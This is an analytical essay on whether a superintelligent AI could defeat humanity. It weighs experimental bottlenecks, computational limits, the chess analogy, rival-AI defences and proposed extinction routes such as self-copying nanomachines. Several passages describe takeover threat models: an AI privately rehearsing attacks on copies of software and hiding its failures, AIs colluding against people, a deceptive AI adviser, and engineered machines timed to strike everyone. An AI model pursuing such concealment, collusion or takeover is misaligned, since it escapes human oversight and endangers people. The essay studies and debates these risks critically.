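|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Thinking becomes instant and the waiting halves | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Thinking becomes instant and the waiting falls tenfold | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |
| The same, except that one year of waiting can't be shortened | 0 | 1.4 | 7 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for biology, where some of the waiting is for things to grow, age or fall ill. A sevenfold speed-up would still be extraordinary, but it is far short of 10,000-fold. The size of the speed-up therefore depends heavily on how much of the waiting an AI could avoid.

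Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways to avoid experiments, beginning with the use of old data. They say that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919, but that the wait delayed nobody. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. The eight years must run from 1911, when Einstein had only an early version that predicted half the correct bending of starlight. He fixed the mistake in 1915 by thinking, more than three years before anyone measured the bending, so the example supports their argument better than they realise. However, the oddity in Mercury's orbit is about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers knew of it only because they had been timing the planet through telescopes for over 150 years. Old data can replace an experiment if somebody has already recorded the right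 thing precisely enough.

They next suggest running many quick, unreliable tests at once. A test that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time is nearly useless alone, but the majority verdict of 101 independent tests like it will be right about 98 percent of the time. The method fails when the tests share a flaw. If a drug affects mouse cells differently from human cells, a thousand dishes of mouse cells will give the same wrong answer.

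In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Jason Kelly, who runs the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, reports that an OpenAI model with access to a robotic laboratory recently beat the best previous result on a biochemistry problem by 40 percent. He attributes this to the model running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred hypotheses, not to it being smarter than scientists. This supports the view that waiting time can shrink a lot. It also supports Lee's view, because the model still had to run the experiments and needed a large laboratory to do so.

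An AI could also combine many tests in one experiment, even if the results took a lot of thought to interpret. Biologists already do this by reducing the activity of a different gene in each of thousands of cells, measuring all the cells together, and using a computer to work out what each change did. A more exotic proposal is a bacterium that takes instructions by radio and does chemistry far faster than laboratory staff. This would save time, but only after someone had designed and tested the bacterium.

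Finally, the AI could skip the test and build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which engineers built so that the clocks could run with or without Einstein's corrections. That was easy because there was one uncertainty and only two serious possibilities. A design with six uncertain features and ten possibilities for each would have to allow for a million combinations. This approach also fails if none of the guesses is right, which is often the case in biology.

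The paper's largest example is the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished in 13 years and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. Overall, the project went only 1.15 times as fast as planned. The rapid mapping at the end is better evidence of a speed-up, and the later fall in the cost of reading one person's DNA, from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000, is stronger still. So a determined effort can remove a bottleneck almost entirely, although this one took many years and a succession of new machines. The project also produced only a list of DNA letters, and working out what they do has been much slower.

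Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the missing data are a deeper problem than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. An AI can't make better use of data that don't exist, and for most tasks the internet has plenty of commentary but few records of people doing them. Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because an AI in a data centre couldn't tell whether its simulated customers or voters behaved like real ones. Reed has found that weeks of planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, become worthless within minutes of the start.

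The argument is persuasive about markets and wars, but weaker for physics, where simulations are often excellent, and one player's bad luck at a board game doesn't prove much. Reed concludes that AI will have to work in the real economy before it becomes superhuman at most things. If so, a sudden takeover by an isolated AI is less likely, but this would do little to stop an AI that people had already put to work everywhere.

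### Knowing the rules without knowing the outcome

An AI with all the data and the correct laws of physics would still have to work out what follows from them, and *The Structure of Opacity* explains why that can be a separate obstacle. A law is like a computer program whose output is the future. Sometimes there is a shortcut to the output. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, for example, gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million without a million additions, but a computationally irreducible process has no such shortcut.

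The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who named the idea, has a favourite example. It starts with a row of white squares with a single black one in the middle, and each new row goes below the last. The colour of each new square depends on the three squares above it (left, centre and right). It is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. The pattern soon looks random. Wolfram suspects that finding the colour of the middle square in the billionth row would take about as much work as filling in the rows one at a time.

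If a process is irreducible, a predictor can't skip steps, but it may still compute each step faster than nature carries it out. Irreducibility is also very hard to prove. *The Structure of Opacity* concedes that the theorems concern the worst case, and that "no shortcut" usually means only that nobody has found one. Reason's claim that markets and ecosystems are irreducible is therefore a plausible but unproven claim about their details.

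An approximate shortcut may also be enough for the weak form of the assumption, which only requires the AI to beat us. The essay cites a chess program that DeepMind trained to judge positions without looking ahead. The program played worse than the engine it had learned from, and the essay presents this as evidence that no compact shortcut exists. But the program still played fast chess at grandmaster level, so it would beat almost any human.

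For atoms, each step of a simulation is itself hard to compute. A quantum particle with two possible states takes two numbers to describe. Two such particles take four, because quantum theory assigns a number to every combination of states, and *n* particles take 2ⁿ. Describing 50 particles takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, which would fill some 18 million gigabytes. Describing 270 takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even insulin, a small protein, has about 3,000 electrons. A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* concludes that building and testing anything large takes fewer resources than simulating it.

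That holds for exact simulation on ordinary computers, but chemists rarely need it. In most molecules, each electron responds mainly to the average effect of the others. Density functional theory, the most widely used approximation, uses this by working with the density of electrons at each point in space and ignoring most combinations of electron positions. Doubling the size of the molecule makes the standard form of the calculation take about eight times as long, whereas it squares the number of values needed for an exact description.

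The approximation introduces errors, which chemistry can magnify because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it. If a calculation gets that energy wrong by 3 kilocalories per mole, a common error for the faster methods, the predicted speed at room temperature will be wrong by a factor of about 150. For some purposes this doesn't matter, but it could ruin a design in which many reactions have to keep pace with one another. A superintelligence might well find better approximations. A large quantum computer, which would have to be built first, would also help because it could represent the quantum state directly.

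AlphaFold 2 is the best evidence that an AI can predict a physical outcome without simulating every step. A standard simulation of moving atoms advances about two femtoseconds at a time (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a protein that takes a millisecond to fold needs 500 billion steps. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape directly. Evolution may have made this easier, since a protein that didn't fold reliably would be no use to the organism.

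### When predictions reach the laboratory

Protein design has improved very quickly. A common task is to design a small protein that sticks to a chosen target. With 2022 methods, usually fewer than one in a hundred designs worked when researchers made them. RFdiffusion, an AI program from David Baker's laboratory in Seattle, raised the success rate to 19 percent in 2023. For BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues published in 2025, the rate was between 10 and 100 percent, depending on the target.

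With a success rate of 20 percent, an AI can make up for failed designs by ordering many versions of each protein. Suppose a device needs ten new proteins. If the AI designs one version of each, the chance that all ten work is about one in ten million. If it orders 20 versions of each, the chance of getting at least one working version of every protein is 89 percent. This takes 200 proteins and one round of testing, which a commercial laboratory could do. But the proteins would then have to work together, and nobody has a comparable success rate for that.

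AI designers have also done well in a blind contest to improve an antibody, a protein that binds to a particular target. Independent laboratories tested 511 antibodies from 29 organisations. The winner, Aureka (2026), reports that its best design bound the target about 2,000 times as tightly as the antibody it started from. However, the target came from the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 and is one of the most thoroughly studied proteins in the world, and the organisers gave the designers experimental data to start from.

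Other problems don't come with so much data. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) points out that predicting how proteins move or interact with drugs may require a lot of new measurements, as predicting their shapes did.

Cells have been much harder to predict than proteins. A typical test is to reduce the activity of one gene and predict how the activity of all the others will change. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven AI models with deliberately simple methods, and none of the seven did better. In a contest the same year, more than 1,200 teams predicted the effects of such changes in human stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every entry had a larger average error than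 a simple baseline. The entries were better at telling the effects of different genes apart.

Some researchers think these comparisons were too harsh. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a recent review, notes that AI models do better on some newer measures and describes the question as open. Models have clearly improved since then. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on 564 million cells. On new test cases, it captured 49 percent of the predictable signal, compared with 33 percent for predicting the average response and 31 percent for the best comparable earlier model.

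Wang and colleagues then used the model to search for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that immune cells can attack. They screened 15,000 compounds on a computer, and some of the model's suggestions worked in laboratory tests, though the effect varied from one line of cells to another. An imperfect model can be very useful for this kind of search. Suppose 15 of the 15,000 compounds would work. Testing at random would find one in every thousand tries, but if the model put five of the 15 among its top hundred, testing those would find one in every 20. The researchers would need 98 percent fewer tests for each working compound, but they would still have to do the remaining tests.

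A designer has to work backwards from the effect she wants to a change that would cause it, which is harder than predicting the effect of a given change. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a test in which three models built to predict the effects of genetic changes did little better than chance at identifying which change had caused an observed effect.

The 2026 contest no longer showed teams how the cells they were tested on respond to being disturbed. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in six cell lines after seeing only undisturbed cells from those lines. Illumina, a DNA-sequencing company, won and credited much of its success to a huge new set of experiments on more than 200 other cell lines. Big advances in prediction in this field have usually followed big advances in measurement.

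Companies and governments are spending money as though they believe AI needs more experimental data. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announces $1.8 billion to produce biological data for AI and support its use. Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs and Meta are contributing $300 million between them, even though they have some of the best AI in the world. More data may not be enough, because measurement noise also limits what models can learn about cells, as the biotechnology company Cellular Intelligence reports from tests of over 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. RNA molecules show which genes in a cell are active, but many current methods detect fewer than half of these molecules.

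A superintelligence would presumably learn more from the same data than today's models do, and nobody knows how much more. But if the instrument never detected a molecule, the superintelligence could only guess at it from the molecules that were detected.

A program can predict that a new material would be stable without showing how to make it. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals and rated about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Researchers elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is encouraging. The same year, an automated laboratory at Berkeley called the A-Lab tried to make 58 materials selected using calculations. Its builders reported making 41 of them in 17 days, a success rate of 71 percent.

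Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists then reviewed the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had made no new materials. In most cases, they argued, the calculations had assumed that atoms of different elements would sit in an orderly pattern, while the real product was probably a known material with those atoms mixed up. The prediction was wrong, and the software that interpreted the measurements failed to detect the error. An AI without human chemists to correct it would need to be much better at noticing when an experiment had failed.

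### Why mathematics went faster

In mathematics, by contrast, AI made major progress in 2026 without a laboratory. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, another AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

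These results should make anyone cautious about claiming that a problem is beyond AI because brilliant people have failed to solve it. They are weaker evidence that AI could work out biology by thought alone, because the definitions in a mathematical problem settle the answer and leave nothing to measure. An AI can also test its mathematical ideas with little computing time, since a computer can check each step of a formal proof, whereas finding out that a guess about a drug is wrong can take months.

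Inductive (2026), a company that predicts the properties of drugs, makes the same comparison. Its models came first among more than 270 entrants in a blind test on 750 compounds, but its co-founder Ben Birnbaum says a lack of data prevents AI in chemistry from matching the progress in coding and mathematics. Each result requires an expensive experiment that may take experts weeks or months. Inductive sells access to such data, so Birnbaum has an interest in saying this, but the record in cell biology suggests he is right.

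The fields most useful to an AI seeking power may therefore be the ones most like mathematics. Breaking into computers is at least partly such a field. An AI with a copy of a program can attack the copy as many times as it likes before it tries the original, and it can keep its failures hidden from outsiders.

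## Whether defeat can be foreseen without saying how

An AI that rehearsed its attacks in private would give outsiders little chance to learn its plans. Critics still ask for an explanation of how a takeover would happen from the people who expect one, who usually answer that they don't have to give one. A novice playing the chess program Stockfish can be sure he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him.

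### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky sets out the reasoning in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He is riding to the airport through a city he doesn't know, with a friend driving. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from another part of the city. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

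Yudkowsky couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves any better than a lesser grandmaster's, because in both cases he would guess whatever looked best to him. But when he calls Kasparov the better player, he is predicting that Kasparov will win. He applied the idea to AI in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He said that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess program Stockfish would move could play as well as Stockfish, and that he can't describe a war with a smarter AI for the same reason.

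The argument has four steps.

1. An agent that is much better than its opponent at some contest will very probably win it.
2. People can know that an agent is much better without being able to work out its moves.
3. A superintelligence would be much better than humanity at a contest for control of the world.
4. So if its goals conflicted with ours, it would very probably win, and we can know this without knowing how.

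A commenter on a rerun of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a series of coin tosses also has unpredictable steps and a predictable total, although coins aren't intelligent. That is true, but a coin doesn't make up for a long run of heads, while a driver who finds a road closed will go round it. Yudkowsky's confidence depends on this ability to correct, which is feedback control again. His confidence is justified only if the driver has a working car and a road to the airport.

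Predicting an outcome without predicting the steps also requires knowing the goal. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goal, yet he and Soares write in their 2025 book that an AI's eventual preferences would be practically impossible to predict. A passenger who doesn't know where his skilled driver is going can still expect the driver to get there. He can also expect to miss his flight, since most places aren't the airport, but he can't conclude that the car will go over a cliff. Similarly, the chess argument would show at most that the AI gets what it wants. To predict that everyone dies, a defender also has to argue that almost any goal the AI might have would lead to our deaths.

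### How well chess matches the world

The first two steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on whether a superintelligence really would be that much better at gaining control of the world. With Stockfish we know the answer from past games. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts its rating at 3,700 on the Elo scale, which measures strength by results, and the human record at 2,882. A player who is *D* points ahead should score on average

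1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. For a lead of 818 points, that is 0.99.

Nobody could have been so sure in the early days of computer chess. As *Chess and Informatics* recounts, programs first beat club players in the 1960s, and in 1968 the chess master David Levy bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, beating Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but only by 3½ to 2½. The people who bet against Levy were right that machines would overtake him, but they couldn't work out when from obvious advantages such as fast calculation. They could find out only from the results of games, and there have been no comparable contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

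Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, told a US Senate forum that once researchers have learned to automate a task, AI has generally overtaken people at it quickly and permanently. Bourgon expects the same for science, persuasion and "strategizing about how to gain power in the larger world". This is a real reason to expect defeat, even without an account of how it would happen. It supports the claim that AI would become better than us at each of those tasks, but it doesn't establish how much better an AI would have to be to win from a weak position.

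Lee argues this point in Understanding AI by contrasting chess with war. Chess has simple, known rules, both players can see the whole board, and they start with equal forces. Generals don't know everything about the enemy, and battles regularly surprise them.

Hidden information by itself is not much protection. The Algorithmic Bridge points out that AI has also mastered poker, Diplomacy and StarCraft, where players can't see everything their opponents have or intend. But hidden information does add luck, which matters more in a contest that happens only once. A poker player with a 55 percent chance of winning each session has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 sessions, but a 45 percent chance of losing if a single session decides the contest.

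A bigger problem for the analogy is that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, titotal, an amateur rated about 1,100, tested how far skill can make up for missing pieces. titotal played ten games against Stockfish, which started without its queen, and lost only one. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

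However, Stockfish isn't designed to play from so far behind. It looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and a side without its queen loses to such an opponent whatever it plays. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* says that LeelaQueenOdds, an engine built for this kind of game, models its opponent as a strong but fallible human and does extremely well. Another commenter beat Stockfish at the first attempt when it was missing a rook, but lost badly to LeelaQueenOdds even though that engine started without its queen.

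In November 2025, 19 stronger players met in Jerusalem to play similar engines that mostly started a rook down. They had 90 minutes each, with 30 seconds added per move, and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that an extra rook may no longer guarantee a master a win against the best engines.

So skill can make up for more missing pieces than titotal's games suggest, especially when the stronger player knows what mistakes to expect. But no engine could win with only a king, because a lone king can't checkmate. We don't know how much intelligence would make up for the lack of an army, or whether an AI attempting a takeover would be more like a player missing a rook or a player with only a king.

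Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would certainly lose, but the modern army already has its weapons, while an AI would have to acquire its own. Lee's historical example has a similar weakness. He notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War while less brilliant politicians stayed in charge. But neither man was trying to seize power, and the difference in intelligence between Turing and Churchill was presumably tiny compared with the difference between a superintelligence and humans.

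### Asking another AI for advice

Lee's best objection is that you can easily avoid humiliation by a chess engine if you run your own copy and play whatever it recommends, which gives you about an even chance of winning. He expects rival companies to release AI of similar ability within months of the first superhuman system, and he thinks people could retrain copies to help defend them. In his view, the relevant comparison is between the best AI and "humans advised by the second-best AI".

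Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that in chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and engines did better than the best people or the best engines alone. The teams have since lost that advantage. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), anyone who ignored an engine's advice today would play worse. The result now depends almost entirely on which side has the better engine.

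Help from an old chess engine isn't enough for a grandmaster to beat a newer one. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a match in July 2014 in which Stockfish beat the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky 3½ to ½, though he had help from Rybka 3, released in 2008. A few weeks later Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, had the same help and lost a two-game match to Stockfish 1½ to ½.

By the Elo formula, a side that follows an engine rated 100 points lower than its opponent should score 36 percent, falling to 24 percent at 200 points and 9 percent at 400. Lee expects the second-best AI to be months behind, not six years. That would probably be close enough if AI were improving steadily, but perhaps not if the leading AI were rapidly improving itself.

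The adviser also has to be honest. A copy of an AI that wanted to take over might want the same thing, and retraining might not change that. *Deception Chess* describes a small experiment on this problem. Alex, a weak player, played against a computer while taking advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make Alex lose. Alex judged each suggested move on its merits and won, but afterwards gave one of the liars a 70 percent chance of being the honest adviser.

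The liar whom Alex trusted had given mostly good advice while planning to betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. This was a single game with a modest gap in skill. It suggests that people can benefit from advisers they can't trust as long as they can judge the advice. Judging it would get harder as the advisers got smarter.

In the Lawfare article *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about rival AIs by arguing that people wouldn't know how to keep any of these systems on our side, so the AIs might cooperate with each other and exclude us. Kraus replies that keeping AI systems on our side may be easier than they think, and that it needn't work perfectly to prevent widespread collusion, because a conspiracy that needed a thousand AIs to keep quiet could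 fail if one of them reported it.

Kraus therefore considers it unsettled whether a misaligned AI would win. People could strengthen many of the obstacles that the AI overcomes in the book's story. Companies could guard their models better against theft, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful system wrote. Kraus's conclusion seems right, because people can add defences against a strong opponent if they act in time, unlike chess players, who can't add pieces to the board.

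### Whether anything could refute the claim

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, because its theory makes predictions about future superintelligences but none that anyone could test on earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the good behaviour of today's chatbots reveals little about what they want, since companies trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. The cookies are consistent with a plot, they argue, but nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

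Most of this concerns what AI systems would want, but Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's claim that people will get only one try, a claim that bears on who would win. They point out that there is a wide range between an agent with no power and one that can easily conquer the world. Microsoft is in the middle, since it would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. If AI systems pass gradually through that range, people will have time to notice problems and correct them.

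The charge also applies to the chess argument. Anyone who doubts that Stockfish would beat them can test this by playing it. People could also refute the claim about superintelligence by building a hostile one and surviving, but the experiment would be safe only if the claim were false.

This makes the claim hard to test but doesn't show that it is false, and the claim that we would survive is equally hard to test in advance. A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. The reader has a point, because governments plan for nuclear war without having to fight one first. But a claim that can't be tested directly needs support from parts that can be, and without much of that support it doesn't justify great confidence. Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky once gave a journalist a 99.5 percent chance of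 being killed by AI, and the chess argument doesn't justify a number like that.

Some parts can be tested. For example, the games with missing pieces are a small test of whether skill can make up for having weaker forces. Defenders could also name an ability they think would be enough for a takeover. In the book's story, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the end of its training, and later takes over the world.

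A real AI that solved the problem without taking over wouldn't refute the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed that every AI able to solve it could also defeat humanity. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes, they offer the story only as an example and say that nobody can know the details. But because the story commits them to so little, it can't gain much support when parts of it come true.

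### Ng's search for a plausible path

In June 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he didn't understand how AI could lead to human extinction and would ask people who thought it could. In October, he reported their answers in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. They had told him that somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that AI might wipe us out without meaning to, as people have wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific".

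That December, Ng gave evidence to the same Senate forum as Bourgon. He wrote in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, "I don't see any plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction". He added that he could not prove AI won't kill us all, just as he could not prove that our radio signals won't attract aliens who kill us all.

The comparison with aliens helps Ng less than he seems to think. If far more advanced aliens arrived and wanted us dead, most people would expect to lose, even without knowing what weapons the aliens had. We don't worry about this because we have no reason to think aliens are coming, but companies are trying to build superintelligence.

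Ng's statement is more useful where he estimates the risk. He gives less than a 0.1 percent chance that a leading AI adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 percent that other leading AIs fail to stop it or raise the alarm, and less than 1 percent that it gains the ability to kill everyone. Multiplying these gives one chance in ten million over the next hundred years. He says the calculation is hypothetical and only illustrates a method, though he believes the risk is vanishingly small.

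The result is very sensitive to the guesses. If each of the three should be ten times higher, the risk is one in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's figure. An AI able to evade every other leading AI would probably also be unusually good at getting weapons, so 1 percent may be much too low for the last step once the others have happened. Even so, Ng's estimate is better than "it could happen", because anyone who disagrees can say which number is wrong.

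### Ten steps or five routes

Multiplying probabilities makes any detailed story look unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that it comes true as told is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.

Each detail that makes the story easier to picture also makes it less likely to happen. But a takeover needs only one route to work. If there are five independent routes and each has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is

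1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

A critic could correctly judge each of the five routes unlikely and still be wrong to conclude that the overall risk is small. Ng's estimate covers only one scenario, so it does not measure the overall risk.

Both calculations assume independence, which isn't realistic. The steps of a story depend on many of the same abilities, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the AI is very capable and each step works 99 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance that it is less capable and each step works 54 percent of the time. Each step is still 90 percent likely to work overall, but the chance that all ten work rises to 72 percent.

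Routes often depend on the same conditions too, which makes it less likely that at least one works. Suppose all five require the AI to stay hidden, and it has a 20 percent chance of doing so. If it stays hidden, each route works half the time. Each still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 19 percent.

| | If independent | With the shared causes above | If all succeed or fail together |
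|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, each 90 percent likely, all work | 35% | 72% | 90% |
| Five routes, each 10 percent likely, at least one works | 41% | 19% | 10% |

One attempt can also affect the next. If people shut the AI down after its first failure, it could try only one of the five routes, and its chance would be 10 percent. If it could fail unnoticed, it might repeat a step or find a way round it, so a takeover could succeed even if the original story didn't come true. These numbers are all invented, and the real ones are unknown. Anyone who multiplies probabilities in this debate should say what the steps or routes have in common, because that can matter as much as the probabilities.

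### What the argument owes its critics

Critics who ask how an AI would win may want a full prediction, one physically possible example, or a reason to think that success is likely. The argument doesn't require a full prediction, because Yudkowsky is right that we can foresee some results without foreseeing the steps. A critic who rejects the argument for lack of an exact plan would also have to doubt that Stockfish will beat a novice.

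The argument does need an example of how an AI could defeat us. Anyone who knows the rules of chess knows that checkmate is possible from the starting position, but nobody has a rule book that shows whether an AI could kill everyone with the means it could obtain. Without an example, we can't tell whether it could. The example needn't be what the AI would actually do, so finding a flaw in one version of, say, the nanotechnology route doesn't refute the whole argument. But if every proposed example needed impossible physics, or equipment that the AI couldn't get, that would be good evidence against the argument.

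An example shows only that something could happen. A meteorite could hit your house tonight, and you could describe exactly how, but you have no reason to expect it. Defenders therefore also need to give a reason to think the AI would succeed. That reason has to cover how large the AI's advantage would be in the skills that bring power, what resources it would start with, and how people and other AI systems would respond. Bourgon's appeal to the record of automation addresses the size of the advantage, and the chess games with missing pieces show that a large advantage in skill can sometimes make up for weaker forces.

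How much more they need to show depends on what they claim. Kraus argues that even a small chance of extinction is too high, and someone who wants governments to take precautions against a 5 percent risk can leave many questions open. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. To support that claim, they would have to show that the AI would almost never lack the necessary means, get caught early or lose to people with AI of their own. The comparison with Stockfish doesn't show any of this.

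## The proposed means of human extinction and the prediction each needs

Defenders of the takeover argument have proposed several ways a superintelligence could kill everyone, and critics have examined a few of them closely. The proposals differ greatly in what the AI would have to predict and in whether it could correct a mistake before anyone stopped it.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The example that sounds most like magic is the molecular assembler, a machine that the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. An assembler would hold one reactive molecule against another at a chosen spot, so that only the intended bond could form. Drexler argued that assemblers could build a huge range of things, including more assemblers, and he warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that self-copying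 machines could threaten all life on Earth.

Yudkowsky turned this into a means of extinction. In his 2022 post, the mail-order route ends with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines made of something as stiff as diamond. In a passage reproduced in *Grey goo is unlikely*, they copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread on high winds, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. If they worked, a single machine would need 53 doublings to produce about a million for every person alive, which would take less than eight weeks at one doubling a day.

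The AI could correct its designs in the laboratory, as on the rest of the mail-order route. But when it struck, it would have to be right that its machines had reached practically everyone, including submarine crews and people on remote islands, because survivors would know they were under attack.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains his exchange of letters with Drexler. Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He argued that the fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that none of his designs had fingers. He said the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machine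 only has to position the molecule, much as enzymes and ribosomes do.

Smalley then wrote that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Without water, he argued, pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably. Drexler answered that a builder who gets the wrong product can change the position or the molecules, or choose something else to build. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water.

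Experiments have now settled part of this dispute in Drexler's favour. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports work at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies. The researchers knocked two hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface to make a reactive spot, brought up a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms, pressed until a bond formed and then pulled away. The carbon stayed where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms. They worked in a vacuum at −269 degrees Celsius, without any water.

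So Smalley was wrong to think that positioning alone couldn't give reliable chemistry, but the list of reactions is still short. The team can place a pair of carbon atoms, lengthen a chain by another pair and remove single atoms. One pattern of eight atoms takes four operations, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time, so about 70 percent of attempts would complete all four. A ribosome has well over 100,000 atoms, and nobody could build something that size without far fewer errors or a dependable way to repair them. Drexler's factories would also have to perform about a million operations a second, while the team in Canada stops to take a picture after each small movement.

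In a companion study, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tool on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 tries, and often tore out a silicon atom instead. The outcome depends partly on which of two bonds breaks first. The calculated strengths of those bonds differed by about 0.7 kilocalories per mole, much less than the 3 kilocalories per mole by which the faster methods of calculation are commonly wrong, so the calculation couldn't determine which bond would break first.

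Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would only remove silicon. They replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which raised the difference to about 7 kilocalories, and they shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 tries. They had designed away the near tie instead of learning to predict its outcome, as a clever designer would under the weak form of the assumption.

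### "Diamondoid bacteria" and the sinking ship

titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) gives the most detailed criticism of Yudkowsky's scenario. It follows the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of scientists who hoped in the early 2000s to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its theorists designed a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. In one simulation the better version of the tool failed four times out of five, while a later simulation had it succeeding every time. The calculations also showed that two tools could stick to each other if they met.

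Nobody found out which simulation was right. The group's only experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months, because the surface is so hard to image that they couldn't tell whether an atom had landed. titotal remarks that a theorist would have had little chance of predicting this difficulty. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

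Some of this is out of date. titotal called the field "fairly dead" in 2023, but it is clearly active now. The recent successes are on silicon, though, which titotal had suggested would have been a more useful material to study. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the collaboration's leaders, co-wrote the 2026 papers.

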